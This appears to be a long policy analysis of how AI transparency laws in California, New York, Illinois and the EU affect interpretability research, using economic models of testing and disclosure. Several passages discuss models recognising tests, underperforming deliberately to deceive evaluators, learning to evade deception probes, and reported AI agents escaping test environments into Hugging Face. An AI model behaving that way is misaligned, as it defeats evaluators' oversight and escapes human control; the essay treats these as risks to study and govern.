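Because Birch must follow its framework, an auditor could ask for the probe's logs and confirm that staff ran it on all 200 transcripts. At Alder, the auditor would confirm that staff had set the 200 hacking tasks. Any recommendations would concern how Alder ensures compliance, not whether it should look inside its model. The law gives the auditor access to materials but no express right to inspect activations or repeat a test. The audit should therefore make existing interpretability claims easier to trust, but it gives companies that do no such work little reason to start.

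Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

### Where a model's internals enter the European Code

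The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant chapter and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

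Appendix 3.4 is the part of the Code that deals most directly with model internals. It requires companies that sign the Code to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores used to select each next word) and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement for white-box access covers the company's own testers and, through Appendix 3.5, the independent evaluators it must normally bring in.

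The strength of this requirement depends on two definitions in the Code's glossary. "Including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so a company can't treat activations as optional. But "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so an evaluator has a good claim to the activations when they want to run a probe, but does not need them when they plan only to set the model tasks. The appendix does not require anyone to choose a method that uses activations.

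Evaluators who study a model after its release have a weaker claim to access. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list does not include activations. Companies may provide this access through an API, the remote connection that software normally uses to send prompts to a model and receive its replies.

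Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic risk, alongside a model's vulnerability to theft and its number of users. Companies must consider these sources when they identify a model's risks. A company might conclude, for instance, that it is more likely to lose control of a model whose decisions it can't explain. But the Code does not require the company to make the model easier to explain. The company could instead restrict what the model can do, or decide that the risk is acceptable.

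Measure 3.2 gives examples of evaluation methods, and interpretability is not among them. The examples are:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and practical tasks
- red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw
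- simulations, and substitutes for tests that would involve classified material

Researchers can examine the internals of a model organism, but the other methods on the list are ordinarily behavioural evaluations. These are only examples, so a company can still use interpretability, but nothing on the list indicates that anyone expects it to.

Where the Code deals with how a model reaches its answers, it mostly relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. The glossary recommends reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings". The examples of safeguards include ways to make this reasoning more transparent, and companies are to tell regulators about changes that matter for judging their safeguards, such as reasoning that has become harder for people to read. Relying on written reasoning was sensible when the Commission published the Code in July 2025, because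 it is much easier to study than activations. That choice looks less sound now that models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Does "state of the art" include interpretability?

Of the Code's provisions, the requirement for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations could put the most pressure on developers. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time. A company therefore can't defend an old test just by saying that its competitors use it too.

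One could reasonably argue that this already covers some interpretability. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. Anthropic has found signs in a model's activations that it recognised a test, even though it never wrote this in its output. A company that tests for deception using only outputs is therefore ignoring evidence that Anthropic has shown how to collect. Measure 7.6 also lists major improvements in evaluation methods as possible grounds for updating the safety report on a model already on sale, and a sufficiently good interpretability method might count.

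A company could also defend a preference for behavioural tests. To draw out a model's full abilities, Appendix 3.2 suggests more computing time, better tools, further training and careful prompting, none of which involves explaining the model's internals. Evaluations must also be accurate, reproducible and representative of how the model behaves outside the test. The company could argue that even a method at the forefront of research may fail these standards.

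The company would make this judgement first, but the EU's AI Office could dispute its reasons. Measure 10.1 requires the company to record why it chose the state-of-the-art methods it relies on, and to give the office that record on request. Under the present text, the office would probably have the best chance of insisting on interpretability when a company has specific grounds to suspect that a model is deceiving its testers. It would have a much weaker basis for asking every company to trace circuits in every model.

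### Could the Code have required it?

The drafters could have made interpretability compulsory but did not. The chairs' statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but not interpretability. The Code's recitals give a general reason for leaving methods open. They call finding the most effective ways to understand these models and make them safe "an evolving challenge". They also state that the Code should encourage companies to advance the state of the art, and should recognise a company that achieves equal or better safety by other means.

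The argument for a firmer rule starts from the Code's requirement that every company assess the risk of losing control of its model, which may arise from deception, power-seeking or resistance to having its goals changed. A model's outputs are hardest to trust in these cases. If the Code required companies to use interpretability to assess them, at least one team at each company would have to examine the model's internals. Under the current Code, a company can give its testers access to activations even if none of the testers has a use for them.

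To require interpretability, the drafters would have had to decide what counts as doing it. If they had named a particular technique, such as sparse autoencoders, it could have gone out of date like any other prescribed test. If they had left the term undefined, a company could have complied by running a trivial probe. The drafters expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so it is more practical for the AI Office to discuss methods with each company than to fix one method for all.

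The open wording was probably the better choice in 2025, provided that someone revisits it. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply. That guidance could identify when evaluators need activations, without any change to the Code.

### Who reads the Model Report

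Before placing a model on the European market, a company that has signed the Code must prepare a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, a description of how staff ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is far more than the summaries California requires.

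The Model Report must also describe the access that the company gave its internal and external evaluators, so the AI Office can find out whether they were able to inspect activations. This is the closest that SB 53, SB 315 or the Code comes to requiring companies to disclose interpretability work, but it still falls short, because a company could give its evaluators every activation in the model and learn nothing from the activations.

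Most of this information stays between the company and the regulator. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies may remove commercially sensitive information from it. So the Code could help the AI Office judge a company's interpretability work, but it would do much less to spread new techniques to other laboratories.

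Incident reports might create more demand for interpretability. Measure 9.2 requires a root cause analysis of a serious incident, covering the outputs that led to it and "the factors that contributed to their generation". But the factors the Code mentions are the inputs and any safeguard failures. A company could report that an attacker used a certain prompt to get past a filter, without examining why the prompt worked on the model. The company has 60 days after resolving the incident to submit its final analysis, which would allow time for a deeper investigation if the AI Office asked for one.

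### Enforcement since August 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A disagreement over what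 counts as state of the art could therefore cost a company much more in Europe than in California.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. None of these subjects is specific to interpretability, though an answer about independent evaluations might reveal whether outsiders had white-box access.

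In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. In one case, agents from two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

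Her last remark is only a modest argument for interpretability. A company that loses track of its agents needs better logs and tighter limits on their internet access before it needs an explanation of their internal computations. Interpretability becomes more useful once the company knows what an agent did and wants to find out why.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, possibly on the ground that they had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the cases go ahead, the Commission could rule for the first time on how thoroughly a developer must evaluate a model.

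The AI Office is also considering how outsiders should examine models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get the kind of employee-like access that Amodei has called for. Its examples of access include models the company uses only internally, training data, usage logs and incident records. Activations are not among them, but the office has invited experts to propose other arrangements.

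The table compares the four sets of rules. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

| Law | Main documents | Who reads them | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Mention of model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Public for the framework and transparency report; state officials for the rest | Attorney general; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | Weights, as something to protect |
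| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports | Public and state officials | State officials; no compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation | None in Cooley's list of common duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus an annual audit report | Public, with redactions; state officials for internal-use summaries and incidents | Independent auditor and attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | Weights, as something to protect |
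| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Safety framework, Model Report, incident reports | AI Office; public summaries where necessary | AI Office and independent evaluators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Activations and gradients for evaluators "as appropriate"; poor explainability as a source of risk |

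## How could a disclosure requirement lead to more interpretability research?

Current laws largely let developers choose which tests to run, so these laws will lead to more interpretability research mainly if they give developers a reason to want it. Amodei's April 2025 essay briefly explains how disclosure might give them that reason.

### The race to the top

Amodei hopes interpretability will become a kind of brain scan for AI that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. For now, he opposes a law requiring such scans, which would be stronger than a disclosure rule, because he thinks the practice is so undeveloped that it is "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

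He therefore proposes that companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He expects this to let companies learn from one another and to show outsiders which ones behave more responsibly. Companies would then compete on responsibility, which he calls a "race to the top".

Suppose Birch, one of the two hypothetical developers from the previous section, reports what its probe for test recognition found. Researchers at Alder, the other developer, read the report and build a similar probe. Meanwhile, a bank that was about to buy Alder's model chooses Birch's instead, because Birch seems to know more about what it is selling. Alder responds to the lost contract by hiring more interpretability researchers. Birch sees its lead shrinking and looks for a better probe.

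This works only if the bank can tell that Birch's probe is worth something and cares enough to change its order. Alder's researchers also need enough detail to rebuild the probe.

The idea predates the essay. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei hoped in 2024 that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. Anthropic told California's expert group in 2025 that transparency could draw companies into "positive-sum competitions", though it did not mention interpretability.

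### Can readers recognise good work?

An example from Amodei's essay shows how hard it is to tell whether interpretability helped. Anthropic had one team deliberately train a flaw into a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability productively. A LessWrong reader who replied to him thought the same experiment showed no obvious advantage for interpretability over other techniques. Both may be right, since a team that found the flaw with interpretability might have found it just as quickly without it. A system card that reported only the success would not settle the question, because readers would also need to know how teams without interpretability tools had done.

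A bank's purchasing department is unlikely to judge interpretability results better than specialists, who have misjudged their own. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers thought represented God, but it also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the features of the same model also got different maps.

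However, the bank could rely on someone else's judgement. Alder's interpretability team, an auditor or a university researcher could probably assess Birch's probe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a game theory study, treats commentators who investigate developers as a possible form of "soft" regulation. But commentators need information about developers to investigate them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's word.

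### Would customers and staff act on it?

Standard economic theory predicts that companies will invest in safety if buyers know how safe each product is and will pay more for a safer one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this incentive is weak for AI because buyers can't judge complex models. Better disclosure could help with that, but not with the second problem the paper raises, which is harm to people who never bought the product. Most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, would not be customers of the company whose model was used, so market pressure may be weakest for the catastrophic risks that disclosure laws cover.

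Individual users do not seem to choose an assistant mainly by how much they trust its maker. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Among those who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, but Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Of those who knew about Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that trust in Claude comes more from using it than from its reputation, though people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it. Either way, Anthropic's relatively full disclosures have not earned the trust of most people who don't use Claude. A bank buying a model for sensitive work might read such disclosures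 more carefully.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can check a developer's safety at a cost to themselves. The developer earns *b* in each round that a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs *c* per round, while an unsafe product brings a penalty *v*. If users never check, a safe developer earns *b − c* per round and an unsafe one earns *b − v*, so a developer earns more by being safe only when *v* is greater than *c*. A user who checks every round abandons an unsafe product after the first round, so over *r* rounds the unsafe developer averages only (*b − v*)/*r* per round.

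Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 2, *v* is 1 and there are 10 rounds. If nobody checks, the unsafe developer earns 9 per round and the safe one earns 8. If everybody checks, the unsafe developer averages 0.9 per round. Safety is then the better choice if at least about 13% of users check. But once most products are safe, a user who skips the checks saves money and loses almost nothing, so users tend to stop checking and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI requires both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

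A disclosure law makes checking easier, which is one of the theoretical model's two conditions. SB 53 doesn't meet the other condition because it sets no penalty for releasing an unsafe AI system. In the theoretical model, a check also reveals whether the product is safe, which a system card cannot do.

Users might instead rely on a regulator. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents an earlier model of the same kind, in which trustworthy development emerges when users base their trust on how effective regulators are, provided that regulation doesn't cost too much. The bank would then have to judge the regulator but not the probe.

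Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. About 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

Disclosure may have more effect inside a company. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy, gives two examples in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. After the company published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, staff who discussed changing a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He also thinks that researchers prioritized better filters for dangerous requests largely because the published policy created pressure for them. Birch's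 promise to run a probe could work the same way, since someone would have to repair the probe whenever it failed on a new model.

Karnofsky found that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A promise to explain everything a model does would probably produce no useful results, while a promise to keep running an old probe would require no research.

Job applicants could also favour the companies with the best safety records. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on Anthropic's earlier commitments. Karnofsky replied that this might be partly true but that he had seen surprisingly few specific cases.

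### When would a company share its methods?

In the same essay, Amodei says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially to "create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. He tells competitors who don't want this to happen that they should invest in interpretability too. But Anthropic's advantage will no longer be unique if it teaches competitors how to get it.

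The two parts of the essay are easier to reconcile if we distinguish disclosing methods from disclosing results. If Birch publishes its method, Alder can copy it cheaply, and the industry gets more pre-release testing but perhaps little new research. If Birch reveals only that it caught a flaw that every behavioural test had missed, Alder has to do research to catch up. Keeping the method secret could therefore lead to more research, although Alder would waste some effort on problems that Birch has already solved. Alder might also decide that Birch was exaggerating.

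A company has the most reason to guard a method when customers will pay for it. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where opaque models are kept out because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. The first company whose explanations satisfied the law could have that market to itself for a while.

A probe for test recognition is unlikely to sell many subscriptions, and Birch may even benefit if Alder uses it, because a disaster at Alder could bring harsh regulation on both companies. Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more readily when a failure would hurt them all and when a rival gains little by not cooperating in return. Both conditions seem to apply to the probe.

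Other methods are harder to classify because a company that finds out why its model makes mistakes can use the explanation to make the model more capable as well as safer. One LessWrong reader accused Amodei of presenting a capability advantage as a safety measure, as if the two did not conflict in a race. Because such methods are commercially valuable, companies have a reason to study them even without a law, but also a reason to keep them from competitors. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, so they will probably disclose mostly the methods they were fairly willing to share anyway.

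Even companies willing to share safety methods may hesitate because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that developers could exchange safety methods, test one another's models and pool computing power. He thinks the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them, and notes that Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance in 2024. A company that publishes a method because the law requires it should face less antitrust risk than one that shares it privately with a competitor.

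Companies have already learned from one another's research without a law requiring disclosure. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team at Google DeepMind had turned to more practical work. The first influence he named was Anthropic's research on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He gave the talk in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

### What happened with safety frameworks

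Anthropic hoped to start a race to the top when it published its safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU then began to require such frameworks. This is the best evidence for Amodei's mechanism, although a safety framework is much easier to imitate than an interpretability team.

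In the same review, Anthropic announced that it would no longer promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor had already released one. A critic asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. GovAI hoped that other companies would copy the new risk reports, but feared that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

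Competition can also discourage safety work. In the simulated AI race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Real companies also have to consider their reputation and the risk of lawsuits. But if the result holds for companies, those that are behind commercially will be the least likely to respond to a competitor's good system card by doing more safety research.

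Karnofsky still expects disclosure to create some pressure, because outsiders can compare what companies publish. He adds that the amount depends on how worried people are about AI risks in general. On this view, disclosure helps a worried public direct its concern at particular companies, but does much less if the public is indifferent.

### A standard that rises with the best developer

The EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations could put pressure on Alder even if no customer read Birch's report. Suppose Birch publishes a probe that catches deception that behavioural tests miss, and other researchers confirm that it works on several models. Alder's tests were state of the art a year earlier but may not be now. The AI Office could ask why Alder doesn't use the probe. Alder would then have to adopt it, find something at least as good, or explain why it is unsuitable. If Alder found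 something better, Birch would face the same question.

The public wouldn't need to understand the probe as long as the regulator did. Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions suggests that this could work, because he found it much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. One company's voluntary work can therefore make it feasible to require the same of the others.

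Birch's incentives are mixed. Publishing the probe also raises the standard for Birch itself, including for future models on which the probe may cost more or work less well. Birch therefore has a reason to keep the probe as an unofficial experiment if it doubts that the probe will last. If it is confident, it has a reason to publish, because it has already paid to develop the probe and Alder has not.

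This route depends on publication. If Birch describes the probe only in its confidential report to the AI Office, the office will know that better evidence is possible but may not be free to tell Alder how to get it. And if Alder can comply by adopting Birch's method, the requirement will lead to more testing but not necessarily more research. Nobody yet knows whether the office will use the requirement to press for interpretability.

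### When good behaviour is weak evidence

Developers may also turn to interpretability because their other evidence is losing its value. Wang and Soni quote a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its models' possible awareness of being evaluated is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess how safe they are. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He adds that investigations of real incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic increasingly has to explain the causes of these incidents to the public.

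Developers would have these problems even without a disclosure law, but a law makes them harder to ignore, because a company that publishes a reassuring test result can expect someone to ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Alder would have no good answer to that question because it has only behavioural evidence.

But Alder could simply admit this. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is one sentence long, and any company could put a similar one in its system card without examining its model's activations. The admission would lead to research only if customers or regulators then refused to accept Alder's tests as sufficient.

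Amodei also compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is informative only if the model has not trained on it. If Birch trained its model until the probe stopped detecting deception, the model might have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. Amodei therefore recommends great caution about training on interpretability results, and advises against using them too often to adjust training within a single run. A company that must publish its readings may be tempted to do both, because a clean reading looks better. If it resists, it will need new probes as the old ones become less reliable, which would create lasting demand for research.

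### What outside researchers can build on

Some of the extra research could happen outside the companies that disclose. Amodei thinks interpretability suits academics and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power. The field already works across institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems, has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and non-profit groups. Outsiders have also built on companies' published work, for example by later tracing Anthropic's Dallas circuit in an open model.

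System cards can also spread methods. Benjamin Sturgeon followed the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in writing a list that inspired Astral Codex Ten's newcomers' guide to interpretability techniques.

Anthropic was publishing system cards and research papers before any state required it to, so a disclosure law adds only what companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. Failed tests are a promising example. If a developer reported that three probes had missed a known flaw, other researchers could avoid repeating the work or try to find out why the probes failed. The developer has little commercial reason to publish this result, but if SB 53 covers it and its framework called for the test, it would have to summarise the result.

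A university researcher who read the summary could build a similar probe for an open model and see whether it failed there too. They could not check what had gone wrong in Birch's model without access to its internals.

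## How could a disclosure requirement lead to less research, or to paperwork instead?

A disclosure law can't make a developer publish a test result it doesn't have, so a developer may choose not to run a test if a bad result would reduce its sales or attract a regulator's attention. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly for medicines and consumer products. A disclosure law could also take up researchers' time without changing the amount of testing.

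### Why a company might choose not to look

Paradoxically, *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller may decide not to test its product only if the law requires it to disclose the results. A seller that is free to keep quiet will test its product and tell buyers what it found.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Alder, the developer that relies on behavioural tests, could pay 2 for an internal audit that uses interpretability to look for a serious flaw. The audit has a 30% chance of finding one. Buyers would pay 100 for a model known to be clean and 0 for one known to be flawed. They would pay 70 for an unaudited model, since it has a 70% chance of being clean.

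If Alder must publish whatever it finds, buyers believe Alder when it says it ran no audit, because hiding a bad result would be illegal. Alder earns 70 without an audit and an average of 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68 with one, so it doesn't audit.

Now suppose the law lets Alder keep quiet. Buyers know that the audit is cheap and that Alder would advertise a good result, so they assume that a silent Alder has found a flaw, and they pay nothing. Alder earns 68 on average if it audits and 0 if it doesn't, so it audits. Buyers won't believe Alder if it says it never audited. If they did and paid 70, Alder could audit in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one, earning an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 − 2 = 89. Alder therefore earns 2 less than it would under a duty to disclose, but buyers find out whether the model is flawed.

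These numbers leave out a major reason for testing, which is to fix what the test finds. If Alder can repair the flaw for 20, a flawed model is worth 80 to it. The audit then yields 70 + 0.3 × 80 − 2 = 92, so Alder runs it even though it must publish the result. Auditing would remain worthwhile for repair costs up to about 93, provided the repair always worked. If a repair that cost 20 succeeded only a quarter of the time, auditing would yield 69.5, and Alder would not audit.

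A disclosure duty is least likely to deter research into flaws that developers know how to fix. If a probe shows that a model recognised some of its tests, staff can rewrite them. Fixing a model that a probe suggests is deceiving people is much less certain to work, because retraining may only teach the model to evade the probe. Developers therefore have the weakest commercial reason to look for flaws like deception, which worry safety researchers most.

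### When silence could mean ignorance

Buyers often can't tell whether a company has found a problem with its product or has never looked for one. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this uncertainty. Each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, but the cost differs between firms, and buyers can't see it. Some firms stay silent because testing was too expensive, so firms with bad results can also stay silent without being identified.

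To extend the illustration, suppose that half of all developers can run the audit for 2, the other half lack the tools, and no one can repair a flaw. If the law permits silence, every developer that can audit does so. Out of 100 developers, 35 announce a clean result, 15 hide a flaw, and 50 have nothing to announce. Of the 65 silent models, 35 are clean, so buyers pay about 54 for a silent model. A developer that can audit averages about 84 if it does and 54 if it doesn't. Under a duty to disclose, it would average 68 with the audit and 70 without, so it would skip the audit.

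Letting makers keep quiet therefore leads to more testing, but buyers pay 54 for models that their makers know to be worthless and underpay for untested models, which are worth 70 on average. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers, and say that they could not find a simple condition for when each is better.

In their model, a firm can still have reason to test under a disclosure duty, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price even when it has to share what it learns. However, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the knowledge is worth only half as much to the firm as to society. A test that cost 7 and was worth 10 to society would be worth only 5 to the firm, so the firm would not run it.

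### How liability changes the result

These results assume that the firm does not pay for the harm its product causes. Polinsky and Shavell then add two kinds of liability.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, firms take the required care, so they never pay, and buyers bear any harm that remains. Buyers therefore still care about the test result, and a disclosure requirement still discourages testing.

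Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so a bad test result doesn't put them off, and the firm loses nothing by publishing it. A disclosure requirement therefore doesn't change how much the firm tests.

Suppose Alder had to pay for all the harm its model caused, and a flawed model would cause harm of 150. Buyers would pay 100 for any model, tested or not. If Alder released the model without an audit, it would earn an average of 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 55. With an audit, it could hold back a flawed model and earn an average of 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68, so it would audit with or without a disclosure law.

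The AI laws are closer to the negligence case. SB 53 does not make developers pay for the harm their models do, and American courts usually ask whether a company behaved reasonably. But negligence may encourage more testing than Polinsky and Shavell's model implies, because the model applies negligence only to how carefully a firm makes its product. In 1932, a court decided that a reasonable tugboat owner would have carried a radio. If a court similarly decided that a reasonable developer would have run a cheap and reliable probe, failing to run it could itself be negligent.

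Strict liability would not completely solve the problem for AI either. A catastrophe could do more damage than a developer could pay for, and the developer has little financial reason to investigate losses beyond that point.

### Can enforcement be too strict?

A company might also run the test and break the law by hiding the result. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that can do this and an agency that may catch it. If the agency catches the firm, the firm loses its profit and pays a fine. The firm reports honestly only if

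(1 − ρ) × π ≤ ρ × F,

where ρ is the chance of detection, π is the profit from hiding the result, and F is the fine.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by hiding one bad result, and would lose that gain if caught. The state would need a 99% chance of detecting the violation to deter it. In Europe, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, which would deter the company from hiding a result for a gain of €100 million if the chance of detection were only about 14%. A real company would also consider its reputation and the chance that an employee might report the violation.

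Stricter enforcement makes firms more honest but, according to Dahm and colleagues, it also discourages them from testing. One reason is that a firm with no results can't be caught hiding them. Another is that when an agency inspects a product and finds nothing wrong, people trust the product more, even if the firm has never tested it. The firm then has less to gain from a good result of its own.

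In their worked example, a product has a 40% chance of being safe and effective and otherwise causes side effects. One of the two customers would suffer more from those side effects. The firm's test is free and gives a clear answer 60% of the time. The table shows what happens under four policies.

| Inspection policy | Chance of detecting a harmful product | Fine | Does the firm test? | Does it report bad results? | Net benefit to society |
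|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | Yes | No | 480 |
| Light, with a heavy fine | 9% | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | 439 |
| Moderate | 34% | 990 | Yes | Yes | 505 |
| Heavy, with a low fine | 63% | 300 | No | It has none | 451 |

Under heavy inspections, both customers trust the product enough to buy it unless the agency finds a problem. The firm stops testing, even though the test is free, because a test could only lose it sales. Light inspections make the firm honest, but both customers still wait for a good test result before they buy, so society pays for inspections and gets no extra benefit. Moderate inspections work best because they reassure one customer while the other still wants to see a test.

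Dahm and colleagues chose their numbers to show that the effect is possible, and did not measure it in any real industry. Under their model, government testing of AI might partly replace a developer's own research. If a bank accepted the EU AI Office's approval of Alder's model as sufficient, Alder would gain fewer customers by building a probe. But the bank's trust would then depend on the office having good methods of its own.

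### When the regulator is stricter than the company

For catastrophic risks, a developer might worry less about lost sales than about a regulator, such as the European Commission, that can take its model off the market.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a company and a regulator that both want to withdraw a product if it is dangerous, but the regulator demands stronger evidence of safety. Suppose the regulator wants to be 90% sure that a model is safe, and the company would settle for 60%. Both start out 95% sure. A test may prove the model safe, prove it dangerous, or be inconclusive, and each inconclusive test makes both of them slightly less confident that the model is safe.

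If the regulator can see every test, the company stops testing when confidence in the model's safety has fallen to 90%, because one more inconclusive result could lead the regulator to withdraw the model. If the company can test in private, it continues and might find proof of danger that convinces even the company to withdraw the model, which would leave both of them better off. Private testing has this benefit only when the company's and the regulator's standards for withdrawing a model are far apart. When the standards are close, the company learns just as much with the regulator watching, and secrecy only helps it keep selling a model that the regulator would have withdrawn.

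Interpretability produces many weak warnings of this kind. A probe might read positive on a few transcripts for reasons nobody understands. That result would worry a cautious official more than it would worry the company's product team, so the company might decide not to run a larger study.

### How far the models apply to current laws

None of these models matches SB 53 exactly. The law requires developers to summarize only the assessments in their own frameworks, so Alder can run a new probe privately and publish the result only if it is good, as long as this doesn't violate the ban on misleading statements. Alder therefore keeps most of its incentive to run new probes, and the law is likely to reduce the sharing of results more than the research itself.

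The European Code comes closer to the economic models because the Model Report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding a model's risks. But the Code also requires state-of-the-art testing, so a company that avoids testing may break the rules. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose everything. Regulators usually know too little to control testing that precisely. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

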